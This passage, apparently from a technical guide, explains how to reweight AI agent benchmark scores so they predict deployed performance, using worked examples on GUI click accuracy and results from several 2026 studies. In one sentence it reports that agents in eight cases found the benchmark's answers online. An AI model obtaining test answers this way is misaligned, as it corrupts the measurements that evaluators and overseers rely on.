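On the benchmark as released, A scores 0.60 × 60 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.10 × 95 = 71.0%, and B scores 67.5%. With items weighted by their shares in deployment, A scores 0.15 × 60 + 0.50 × 85 + 0.35 × 95 = 84.8%, and B scores 88.2%. Both scores rise because small targets are rarer in deployment, and B overtakes A because A is better only on small targets.

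The last row of the table gives another way to reach the same result. Each item's weight is q / p, its stratum's share in use divided by that stratum's share in the benchmark, and the score is the weighted average over all items. A stratum holds p × n of the n items, so an agent with accuracy a gets p × n × a of them right. Multiplying by q / p gives q × n × a, and dividing by n leaves q × a, the stratum's term in the standardized score. In the example, a correct click on a large target adds 0.7 points to the score, 14 times as much as a correct click on a small one.

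The evaluator has to recompute the weights if some items drop out. If the software crashed on half of the large-target items, the old weights would give that band only 21% of the total instead of 35%. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) has a similar problem when it rewrites test prompts in different writing styles. Some prompts yield no acceptable rewrite, and how often this happens depends on the question's difficulty. The study therefore weights each difficulty level back to its share of the original prompts. The score then reflects the original benchmark's mix of difficulty, which may still differ from the mix in deployment.

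### The assumption behind the weights

Standardization is correct only if an agent's accuracy within each stratum is the same in the benchmark and in deployment. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. Their formula for a deployment-weighted score lets the frequency of each kind of item change but keeps the chance of success on each kind fixed.

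An error in the accuracy measured for one stratum affects the score in proportion to that stratum's share in use. If medium targets in real software are harder than those in the benchmark, and both agents get 5 points fewer of them right, both standardized scores are 2.5 points too high and B's lead is unaffected. But B's advantage on medium targets may come from a kind of menu that the office's programs don't have. If B's accuracy on medium targets is 6.8 points lower in use than on the benchmark, and A's is unchanged, the two agents do equally well in use.

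Such a problem wouldn't show up in the weights, which depend only on how many targets fall in each band. Narrower strata make the assumption more plausible, since two 15-pixel checkboxes are more alike than two arbitrary small targets, but each stratum then has fewer items. Testing the assumption requires graded results from actual use.

Evaluators also shouldn't choose the strata after seeing which choice favors which agent. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) applies the same weighting to experiments on an online service's users. It sets the boundaries between strata before the analysis, rejects results if any stratum has fewer than 50 users, and shows the weighted and unweighted results side by side. These rules carry over well to benchmarks, and the large-target band in the example, with exactly 50 items, would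 just meet the minimum.

### Strata with few or no items

Standardization fails if the benchmark has no items from a stratum that occurs in deployment, because there is no accuracy to multiply by that stratum's share. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calls the strata in which every compared agent has been tested their common support. For example, in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs, Llama 3.3 has no runs on the tasks from VisualWebArena, so a comparison of all four agents has to leave those tasks out, even though the other three attempted them.

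Suppose caret positions make up 5% of clicks in deployment, the benchmark has none, and the three size bands share the other 95% in the same proportions as before. B's lead on the tested bands contributes 0.95 × 3.4 = 3.2 points. Caret positions would add 5 points if B always hit them and A always missed, or subtract 5 if the reverse happened. B's real lead could therefore be anywhere from −1.8 to 8.2 points, even if every measured accuracy were exact.

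The evaluator can publish that range or limit the claim to clicks other than caret positions. An evaluator who scales up the other weights to fill the gap without saying so is assuming that agents do as well on caret positions as on other clicks, which PointerBench's results contradict.

Running the existing items more often doesn't help either. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for benchmarks whose items lie along a scale of difficulty. If a model improves only within a range that contains no items, no number of repeated runs can reliably detect the improvement. To fill such a gap, they have an AI model rewrite existing questions until one falls near the middle of it, and people check the result. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

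A stratum with only a few items has an accuracy, but a very uncertain one. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, improve such estimates by borrowing information from other strata. Their method builds on a standard survey model, in which the estimate for a stratum is

γ × (its own accuracy) + (1 − γ) × (the accuracy predicted from other strata), with γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

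Here d is the sampling variance of the stratum's own accuracy, and σ² measures how far strata typically lie from the model's predictions. Suppose an agent gets 4 of 10 items right in a stratum where the model predicts 60%, and strata typically differ from the predictions by 10 percentage points. Then d is 0.024, σ² is 0.01 and γ is 0.29, so the estimate is 54%. With 200 items and the same accuracy, γ would be about 0.89 and the estimate 42%. Kawano and colleagues tested their version on a benchmark and on graded conversations with AI systems, where they knew every outcome, and found it more accurate than using each group's own data alone. The method works less well for a stratum unlike all the others, and that difference may be why the evaluator made it a separate stratum.

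### When only separate totals are known

An evaluator may know how often each target size and each target type occurs in deployment, but not how often each combination occurs. For example, the sizes might come from one log and the share of icons from another. Raking finds weights that match both sets of totals. It scales the weights to match the size totals, then scales them to match the type totals, which slightly disturbs the match on size, and repeats the two steps until both sets of totals match.

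Suppose half of the 500 items are icons and half are text, but 30% of targets in deployment are icons. Weighting the items to match the target sizes in deployment first lowers the share of icons to 36%. Scaling icons to 30% then leaves small targets at 14.1% instead of 15%. Repeating both adjustments a few more times gives the shares below.

| | Text: items | Icons: items | Text: raked share | Icons: raked share |
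|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120 | 180 | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| Medium | 90 | 60 | 33.4% | 16.6% |
| Large | 40 | 10 | 29.5% | 5.5% |

The weighted totals for size and type now match deployment, but the share of each combination is partly a guess. Raking keeps the benchmark's association between size and type, and the two logs don't show whether that association holds in deployment. Small icons could therefore make up anywhere from 0% to 15% of real targets.

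If icons are harder than text by the same amount at every target size, the score depends only on the totals for each feature. The combinations matter when the gap varies with size. Suppose agent A scores 25 points lower on icons than on text among small targets, but only 10 points lower among medium ones. If every small target in use were an icon, with correspondingly fewer medium icons, A's real success rate would be about 1 point below the raked score. An evaluator can check the benchmark results for this interaction, and needs a joint log only if it exists.

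Experience with surveys supports this caution. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) raked a set of invented people to match population totals for three characteristics. The combinations of those characteristics still didn't match, though the mismatch was only about a tenth to a seventh as large as it would have been if the characteristics had been unrelated. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), raking moved the average result by at most 0.15 points. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that its panels were sound, since raking "cannot repair absent joint-distribution evidence".

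Raking to the wrong totals makes a score worse. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI assistants. Raking that sample to the ages and education of all adults would have made it resemble a population that includes people who don't use them. An evaluator would make the same mistake by weighting an office agent's benchmark to match what the general public clicks on.

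### What weighting does to precision

Unequal weights usually make a score less precise, because a few items can dominate it. The usual summary is the effective sample size, introduced by the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 3,993 for 5,410 respondents after weighting, which is typical for a survey. The weights in the benchmark example are more uneven. They add up to 500 and their squares to about 1,048, so the effective sample size is 250,000 / 1,048, or about 239, less than half the actual number of items.

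The effective sample size can mislead because it is calculated from the weights alone, as if every item's result were equally variable. Here the items with the most weight are large targets, which both agents almost always hit, so their results vary little. The items with the least weight are small targets, where results vary most. As a result, Agent A's standardized score has a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points, slightly smaller than the 3.8 points for its unweighted score. The effective sample size is a quick warning that a few items may dominate the score, but the margin of error must be calculated separately.

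For the difference between two agents, that calculation is

variance of the lead = q₁²v₁ / n₁ + q₂²v₂ / n₂ + … + qₖ²vₖ / nₖ,

where n is the number of items in a stratum and v is the variance of the difference between the agents' results on one item. If their errors are independent, v is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), with a and b the two accuracies written as fractions. B's lead of 3.4 points then has a margin of error of 4.4, so the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 7.8 and includes zero. A's lead of 3.5 points on the unweighted benchmark is no better established, with a margin of 5.3.

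Two agents that attempt the same items rarely make independent errors, since both are likely to miss a badly labelled icon. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the difference item by item instead of subtracting two separate scores. If, in every band, the better agent hits every target that the other one hits, the margin of error on B's lead shrinks to 2.8 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 6.2. The same accuracies can therefore establish B's lead or leave it in doubt, depending on which items each agent missed. A leaderboard that publishes only the accuracy in each stratum omits that information.

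### How much weight has to move to change the winner

An evaluator who doesn't know the mix of tasks in deployment can still ask how much the mix would have to change to alter the agents' ranking. Huang calls this the sign-flip radius, defined as the smallest change in the mix that removes an agent's lead, using only strata in which both agents have results.

Agent A leads by 10 points on small targets but trails by 7 on medium and 4 on large ones. Moving one percentage point of weight from small to medium targets therefore lowers A's overall lead by 0.17 points, and moving it from small to large lowers the lead by 0.14. The smallest shift that removes A's 3.5-point lead is 3.5 / 0.17 = 20.6 percentage points from small to medium targets. Small targets would then make up 39.4% of the mix and medium ones 50.6%. Huang's radius adds up the absolute changes in all the shares, so it counts both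 the decrease for small targets and the increase for medium ones, giving 41.2 percentage points, or 0.412.

A stays ahead on the measured accuracies in any mix that requires moving less weight than this. The mix in use requires moving 45 points out of the small band, more than twice the minimum. Starting from the mix in use, moving 20 points from medium to small targets would erase B's lead and bring small targets to 35% of the total. An evaluator who estimates from a log that small targets make up between 10% and 20% of the total doesn't need a more precise figure to decide which agent has the higher estimated score.

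The radius is calculated as if the measured accuracies were exact, so even a large radius doesn't rule out that a lead is due to sampling error. The calculation also treats all shifts between strata as equally plausible, although a different screen resolution may be enough to move 20 points between neighboring size bands, while moving 20 points from web pages to circuit design would require a different job.

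### Huang's test of agent leaderboards

Huang combined these steps into a procedure for deciding whether one agent on a public leaderboard is better than another. The evaluator first states the intended mix of tasks, who or what judged success, and the smallest difference that matters, which Huang sets at 2 points when there is no better rule. The procedure then checks common support, standardizes both scores, and calculates an interval for the difference by resampling the tasks. Each pair gets the first label that applies:

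| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The intended mix includes tasks that one of the agents never attempted. |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert judgments and an automatic grader pick different winners. |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the difference is below 2 points. |
| Target-sensitive | The new mix reverses the order or changes the difference by more than 2 points, beyond what chance would explain. |
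| Stable | None of these problems applies. |

With independent errors, the comparison of A and B is underpowered under the deployment mix, so the data can't establish which agent is better in use. The procedure also keeps any later warnings that apply, and one applies here because changing the mix moves the difference between their scores by 6.9 points (interval 2.7 to 11.1). The whole interval is above the 2-point limit, so the choice of mix matters.

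Huang first tested the procedure on simulated agents whose real success rates were known. In 300 simulations of each of five situations, it gave the right label between 95.7% and 100% of the time. A simpler rule that ignored chance when judging the effect of the mix wrongly labeled 47 of 300 stable comparisons as target-sensitive.

Another simulation tested the accuracy of the scores. Four agents attempted four kinds of tasks, which made up 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% of the benchmark but 25% each of the intended mix. Standardization reduced the average error from 1.84 to 1.28 percentage points. The remaining error comes from the limited number of tasks. The main assumption of standardization is that an agent's success rate on each kind of task is the same in both mixes. The simulation made this true by design, so the result applies when the assumption holds and is no evidence that it holds for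 real benchmarks.

Grading mistakes caused more error than a mismatched mix of items. When an unreliable automatic grader judged success, the average error was 0.0804, and standardization alone reduced it only to 0.0401. Also correcting the grader against expert judgments reduced it to 0.0144.

The largest real test used results from 134 agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. The usual score counts every problem equally, so repositories with more problems have more influence on it. When Huang gave each repository equal weight, scores shifted by up to 12.0 points. One agent that had tied for first place at 79.2% fell to 76.8%, and another, originally at 78.8%, took first place with 78.0%.

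The ten agents with the highest original scores form 45 pairs, of which 5 were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. When Huang widened the intervals to account for the 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. Equal weighting changed the difference by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs, so the mix often mattered as much as the gaps people read from the leaderboard. But 500 problems were too few to show which agent was better under the new mix.

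Huang presents equal weight per repository as a plausible alternative, but it doesn't estimate deployment, because no developer's work is likely to divide evenly among these 12 projects. It also gives repositories with few problems great influence, which widens the intervals. A company that weighted the repositories by their similarity to its own code might get a different order and a different number of unresolved pairs.

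On other leaderboards, the mix mattered less. Equal weights changed scores by up to 9.2 points on DataAgentBench, which tests data analysis, but by at most 2.7 on the Open Agent leaderboard and 2.2 on tau2-bench, which tests customer service. However, all six of Huang's pairwise comparisons on tau2-bench were underpowered, so a score that barely changes under a new mix may still be too imprecise to rank agents.

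### Other ways to match the mix

Reweighting old results takes little effort, but an evaluator can also change the items or choose the weights by another rule. The table shows the results of applying several methods to agents A and B. The margins assume independent errors, and the last row assumes that the measured accuracies hold for new items.

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | B's lead | Margin of error |
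|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark as released | 71.0% | 67.5% | −3.5 | ±5.3 |
| Weights matched to use | 84.8% | 88.2% | 3.4 | ±4.4 |
| Equal weight per band | 80.0% | 80.3% | 0.3 | ±4.2 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 82.9% | 86.2% | 3.3 | ±4.7 |
| Items deleted to match use | 84.8% | 88.2% | 3.4 | ±7.3 |
| 500 new items drawn from use | 84.8% | 88.2% | 3.4 | ±3.9 |

Deleting items until the rest have the right mix produces a benchmark that needs no weights, which is convenient for a public leaderboard, but it wastes data. If the 500 items include only 50 large targets, and these must make up 35% of the benchmark, the evaluator can keep only about 140 items.

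Weighting the bands equally is reasonable when the evaluator knows nothing about use and the bands have some meaning of their own. But the result depends on where the evaluator drew the lines between bands. Splitting the small band in two would raise the weight of small targets from a third to half, and A would lead again, by about 2 points if accuracy were the same in both halves.

A cap on the weights stops a handful of items from dominating the score, but the score then reflects a slightly different mix of tasks. With a cap of 2, large targets count for 23.5% of the total instead of 35%, and both scores come out almost 2 points too low. The effective sample size rises from 239 to 284, yet the margin of error for B's lead grows, because the cap shifts weight from large targets to medium ones, whose results vary more. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) tested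 a less abrupt way of softening weights on deliberately biased samples of registry data. It seemed to help with small samples but not with large ones, as expected, because more data reduce the noise that softening is meant to control but not the bias it adds.

Adding items avoids that bias. In the example, another 46 large targets would lower the highest weight to less than 2 and reduce the margin of error to 4.1 points.

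If the evaluator can still choose all the items and only one mix matters, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) recommends drawing them from the intended mix, so that each item counts equally. When all items cost the same, a classical rule of survey design can do slightly better on the same budget by making the number of items in each stratum proportional to q × √v. In the example, this rule gives about 127 small, 271 medium and 102 large targets, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The medium band gets the most items because it is common in use and its results vary considerably.

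Items taken from real use have another advantage, which may matter more than the smaller margin: they contain the icons, menus and instructions that agents meet in deployment, so the score no longer depends on benchmark items being as hard as real ones. But the evaluator has to draw them at random. Kawano and colleagues note that the interactions that reach a human grader are often those that someone complained about or flagged. They tested the effect on conversations that users had rated, drawing samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as others. The average rating remained biased however many responses they included, and the 95% intervals missed the true value much too often.

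Oversampling doesn't bias the score if the evaluator sets and records each item's chance of selection, then weights the item by the inverse of that chance. A click that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten clicks, and one that had a 1 in 2 chance counts as two. An evaluator can therefore sample extra clicks on small targets from a log to measure performance on them well, and still recover the right average.

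Human grading is expensive, but an automatic grader can reduce how much of it is needed. Suppose an AI model grades 10,000 logged clicks and marks 90% as correct. People then check a random 300 of them and find that the model's grades are 4 percentage points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 86%. This estimate is unbiased even if the model grades poorly, though better grading makes it more precise.

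When the log leaves the shares uncertain, it is best to score the agents over a range of mixes. Suppose the log shows only that small targets make up 10% to 30% of clicks, medium ones 40% to 60%, and large ones the rest. B's lead is smallest, at 1.0 point, when 30% are small and 40% medium, and largest, at 4.4 points, when 10% are small and 60% medium. The score is linear in the shares, so the extremes always lie at the corners of the range, and the evaluator needs to calculate only those. The evaluator can claim that B is better under every mix in the range only if B passes a statistical test at every corner. Hait notes that each test can use the ordinary significance level, with no correction for the number of corners.

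*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version. Its main score gives 40% of the weight to school mathematics problems and smaller shares to three other benchmarks. It then recalculates the score with equal weights and with weights that favor particular tasks. The researchers chose these alternatives by judgment, so they show how sensitive the score is to the weights but not which mixes are likely in deployment.

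### Deployment scores beside a module for rare failures

Gans proposes publishing several numbers instead of one. The reporting template in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* keeps the benchmark's usual average so that readers can compare it with older results. It adds a measure of how uneven performance is, such as the score in the worst tenth of task types, and deployment-weighted scores for a few typical settings, such as consumer chat, office work and coding. A separate module reports on rare but serious failures.

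The deployment-weighted score is direct standardization, with task types as the strata and weights from usage logs or similar records. For evaluators without such records, Gans suggests reporting the spread of the error rates across task types, divided by their average. In the example, this ratio is 0.74 for agent A and 1.10 for agent B, so B's score is likely to depend more on the mix of tasks. The ratio doesn't indicate whether an equally weighted average is too high or too low. For A, that average is 80.0%, below its 84.8% success rate in deployment, because hard targets are rare there.

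The separate module is needed because correct weights make rare tasks almost invisible. Gans gives a formula for combining an ordinary benchmark with one of rare cases:

combined score = (1 − π) × ordinary score + π × score on rare cases,

where π is the share of rare cases in use. If π is 1% and agent A succeeds on only half of them, its score falls from 84.8% to 84.4%. The combined score is the right forecast of average success, but nobody could tell from it that the agent fails every second time on a particular kind of task. Drawing 500 new items from use wouldn't reveal this reliably either, because only about five of them would be rare cases. A module with 200 such items would measure the failure rate to within about 7 points.

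Gans suggests using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite models to repeat common misconceptions, as a separately scored module for rare cases. For an agent that clicks buttons in software, the module might test whether it can avoid a Delete button next to the Archive button it was told to press. The ordinary score then needs no extra weight for rare cases. An operator can use it to predict how often the agent will finish its work, and use the module's score to predict how often the agent will fail when a rare case comes up.

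## How to check that the weighted score predicts deployed performance

A weighted score is a forecast of how often an agent will succeed in use. An evaluator can test it by recording it in advance and comparing it with the agent's actual success rate. The comparison also tests the assumption behind the weights, that the agent is as accurate in use as on the benchmark.

### Comparing the forecast with later results

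Before the test, the evaluator fixes the strata, the weights, the version of the agent, its tools and the rule for judging success. After the agent has worked for a few weeks, the evaluator draws a random sample of tasks from that period and gives them to graders who don't know the forecast. The tasks have to come from after the evaluator fixed the weights, because weights taken from the test period would match its mix of tasks automatically, and the test couldn't reveal a change in use.

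The evaluator then compares the error of the weighted score with that of the unweighted score. The forecast for agents A and B in the previous section assumed that 15% of targets in use are small, 50% medium and 35% large. Suppose the targets in the later log are 25% small, 50% medium and 25% large, and both agents are 5 points less accurate on small and medium targets than they were on the benchmark.

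| | Agent A | Agent B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted score | 71.0% | 67.5% | −3.5 |
| Weighted score | 84.8% | 88.2% | 3.4 |
| Later success in use | 77.5% | 79.5% | 2.0 |

The agent that performs best in deployment also has the highest weighted score, but the weighted score's average error is 8.0 points, not much lower than the unweighted score's 9.3. For agent A alone, the unweighted score is closer to deployed performance because it counts too many small targets, which happens to offset A's lower accuracy in deployment. A test on one agent can therefore favor the wrong method by luck, so it is safer to test several.

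The evaluator can also split the error into two parts. With q and a for the forecast shares and accuracies, and q′ and a′ for those in the later log,

actual success − forecast = sum of (q′ − q) × a + sum of q′ × (a′ − a).

For agent A, the change in the mix accounts for 3.5 of the 7.3 points, and the lower accuracy accounts for the other 3.8. New weights would remove only the 3.5 points caused by the change in the mix.

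Chance produces some error too. With 500 graded clicks, A's success in use has a margin of error of 3.7 points, and so does its weighted score. Together, these margins allow a gap of about 5 points by chance, but the forecast was off by more than that. When the weighted and unweighted forecasts are close, much larger samples are needed. Measuring A's success to within 1 point would take about 6,700 graded clicks. Comparing both scores with a very simple forecast, such as the previous agent's success rate last month, is also useful because a benchmark that predicts no better than that adds little.

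Many companies are far from running such a test. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating it.

### A production agent tested over 52 days

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses this kind of design on an agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's developers test it on 519 questions written by the company's analysts, and each full run takes about three hours. The paper examines how well a run on fewer questions can estimate the score on all 519. It uses 574 past runs from a 52-day period, with the 287 runs from days 1 to 28 used to choose questions and weights and the 287 from days 29 to 52 used to test those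 choices.

The weighted subsets rely on a model from educational testing, the Rasch model, in which the chance that a run passes a question is

1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)),

where θ is the ability of the agent in that run and β is the difficulty of the question. She and Lin sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into as many equal groups as they wanted questions, and took the question nearest the middle of each group. Each question's weight was its group's share of the benchmark. Because the groups were about equal in size, the weights were nearly equal too, so most of the benefit came from spreading the questions evenly over the range of difficulty.

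They also tried adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the previous answers. It picks the question whose outcome is hardest to predict and then estimates the results of the questions it skipped. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Questions run | Random subset | Weighted subset | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 8.10 | 10.94 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.37 | 6.46 |
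| 100 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

With 200 questions, weighting reduced the error by about a third of a point. A random subset needed about 250 questions to do as well. An adaptive test that allowed for several kinds of ability had an even lower error, 1.03 points at 200 questions. More complicated weights could increase the error. When She and Lin grouped questions by their pattern of past results and weighted one question per group, the error at 200 questions was 2.51 points, worse than random sampling.

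Ranking runs correctly was easier than estimating their scores. One method reran only the questions whose results had recently varied and reused the old results for the rest. With 20% of the benchmark rerun, its scores were off by 7.4 points on average, but its ranking of the runs had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ranking. A random subset of about the same size had nearly the same correlation and an error of only 2.9 points. A validation should therefore report both score error and ranking agreement.

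The weighted subsets also worked on 299 runs from five other families of agents, where the error with 200 questions was 1.49 points, compared with 1.86 for random subsets. She and Lin put the weighted subsets into regular use because they were simpler to run than adaptive tests, although less accurate. They advise choosing new subsets after any substantial change to the model, prompts or tools, and occasionally running the full benchmark as a check.

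All these errors are measured against the full benchmark score, which isn't the same as success for users. An automatic grader judged the answers, and analysts wrote the questions for testing. If users ask harder questions than the analysts did, a subset that matches the benchmark score to within 1 point overstates users' success about as much as the full benchmark does. The dates, the fixed weights and the comparison with random subsets are worth copying, but a test of deployed performance needs graded results from users' own tasks in place of the full benchmark score.

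### Learning the weights from preferences

If an evaluator already knows which systems users prefer, the weights can come from those preferences instead of from a log of tasks. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried this with published results from 4,576 language models on six benchmarks. They removed models with incomplete results, which left 4,364. They then created the preferences from one held-out benchmark and learned weights for the 21,065 questions in the other five.

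A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on the questions. For every pair in which model i should rank above model j, the training procedure adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores. If the preferred model leads by 2, the penalty is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the penalty is 2.13. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible, so questions that preferred models tend to answer correctly gain weight.

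The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones that were not used in training. The table shows the share of pairs each method ordered correctly when the preference was for helpful answers, as judged by ArmoRM, one of the study's automatic raters. Random guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly.

| Models tested | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
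|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 billion parameters | 60.5% | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Over 70 billion parameters | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |

This is a large improvement, but it depended on the rater. With another rater of helpfulness, learned weights ordered 62.0% of the pairs of largest models correctly, no better than the best single task, at 62.1%. The equally weighted score had almost no relation to that rater's preferences, and Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark that already agrees somewhat with the preferences.

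It also needs data on around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions if the evaluator doesn't know which ones are most informative. Twenty well-chosen models were enough in most settings, but the researchers found them by trying many groups and checking which worked best. They failed when they tried to pick a good group in advance based on the models' families and generations. Reducing the number of questions was easier, as about 1,500 selected with an existing method for shortening benchmarks worked as well as the full set.

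The preferences came from automatic raters, not from people who used the models. The raters, trained on preference data from people or from GPT-4, scored the models' answers to the held-out benchmark. The study therefore shows that weights can carry over from small models to large ones, but not that they predict what users will choose at work.

Learned weights also give a different kind of result from weights based on a log. The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so it can produce a good ranking without estimating how often any model succeeds. The formula also allows negative weights, which would lower a model's score for a correct answer. A buyer choosing between agents may accept these limitations, but an operator who needs to know how many tasks will fail can't use such a score.

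### Errors that weights can't repair

Weighting can't correct an accuracy figure that is wrong within a stratum, and faults in the test can make it wrong. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on nine models, now old, on nine benchmarks. They then used a language model to examine 1,634 records from three of the benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and such faults caused 8 of its 20 failures. Excluding those 8 tasks would raise its success rate from 80% to 87%. Faults can also raise scores. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online.

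The tools around the model can matter as much as the model. Lu and colleagues tested the same models in several commercial agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in Codex, while GPT-5.2 scored 39.5 in Claude Code and 54.9 in GitHub Copilot. The effect of the product depends on the model, so no single correction for the product would work. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern in web tasks, where Claude models did better with one browser framework and OpenAI's models with another. The evaluator has to test the combination of model and tools that people will use, just as the test has to match whether the deployed agent has access to the accessibility tree or only to pixels.

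The strata may also leave out a feature that matters, such as whether an instruction names a spreadsheet cell or requires the agent to count rows or columns to find it. One sign of this is that the agent does worse in deployment than on benchmark items in the same stratum. Sorting the failures by program, language or type of instruction may show which feature is missing. The evaluator can then add it to the next forecast, but not to the current one.

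Changes in use are easier to detect, because an evaluator can track each stratum's share of the log without grading anything. If the shares change, the evaluator can correct the forecast by updating the weights, as long as the benchmark covers the new mix.

### From clicks to whole tasks

People care about finished tasks more than clicks. Suppose a task takes N clicks, the agent hits each target with probability p, errors are independent, and any miss ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability

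p × p × … × p = p^N.

An agent that hits 98% of its targets completes 67% of tasks that require 20 clicks, while one that hits 99% completes 82%. A small error in a weighted click score could therefore cause a large error in a forecast of completed tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a person, the success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed number of minutes. Measured in clicks, the success rate halves every 34 clicks at 98% accuracy per click and every 69 at 99%. The paper offers constant risk as a baseline for finding where agents depart from it, which real agents do for several reasons.

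Agents can recover. If a miss does no harm and the agent notices it, a second try with the same 98% chance raises success on each target to 99.96%, and the agent completes 99% of the 20-click tasks. Many errors are harder to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with three states, which can be called clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails for good with probability b. With q = 2% and b = 5%, the chance that a run is clean after 20 steps is

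| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Clean after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 93% |

A 10% chance of recovery per step helps almost as much as halving the number of misses. In this model, long runs succeed mainly when the agent notices and corrects its errors, which a benchmark of single clicks doesn't test.

How often agents recover from mistakes varies greatly between kinds of work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. They did so in 72% of these runs in software engineering, where failing tests and error messages reveal many mistakes, but in only 19% in general command-line tasks, where agents usually noticed the mistake but couldn't fix it. None of the runs involved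 clicking. An agent in a graphical program may get little feedback, since a click on the wrong checkbox produces no error message.

Errors also come in clusters. In the command-line tasks, 5.3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% after a wrong one. Part of this difference may be because some runs involved harder tasks throughout. At these rates, about 11% of the steps in a 33-step run would be wrong, and 17% of runs would have no errors. If errors occurred independently at the same overall rate, only 2% of runs would have none. Clustering therefore makes flawless runs more common for a given error rate, but a run with one error often has many.

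*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that correlated errors push success below what the formula predicts, because they make the number of errors vary more from run to run and so leave fewer runs with none. Correlation does increase the variation, but that doesn't imply fewer error-free runs. If an agent hits all 20 targets in 98% of runs and misses all 20 in the rest, it completes 98% of tasks, while the formula predicts 67%.

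*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the formula on tasks in which agents send requests to other programs. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the segments when it attempted them separately, so the formula predicts about 35% success on chains of 20. It completed 72.7% of those chains. Some of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the last segment and the earlier results that later segments depend on. The rest probably comes from clustering, because a model that can handle the early segments of a workflow can usually handle the later ones too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, takes a similar view, that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but real runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

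Misses can cluster simply because a task uses the same control several times. If a task needs 20 clicks on only five controls, and the agent either always hits or always misses a given control, the chance of success is 0.98⁵, or 90%. Retries don't help with consistent misses, because an agent that mistakes one icon for another will probably make the same mistake again. The 99% success rate with retries therefore applies only to misses that happen by chance.

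### How much grounding accuracy affects task success

Studies that change only the part of an agent that locates targets show how much clicking matters. Wang and colleagues did this with single-application tasks from MMBench-GUI. GPT-4o alone located 2.9% of targets in the test of grounding (locating targets) and completed 9.4% of the tasks. When it passed its instructions to a specialist model that located 64.3% of targets, the pair completed 26.6%. The specialist alone completed 23.0%, so adding GPT-4o as a planner raised success by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers conclude that grounding was the main bottleneck.

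That was true of an agent that could barely click, but the same study gives less reason to expect small differences in grounding to matter. Another specialist located slightly more targets, 65.7%, but led to slightly fewer completed tasks, 25.1%. In other results from 2025, better grounding also went with higher success. Xie and colleagues report that their improved grounding models raised success on two benchmarks of complete computer tasks. In *GUI-Actor*, success on 49 Windows tasks ranged from 4.0% to 12.2% depending on the grounding model, or only two to six tasks.

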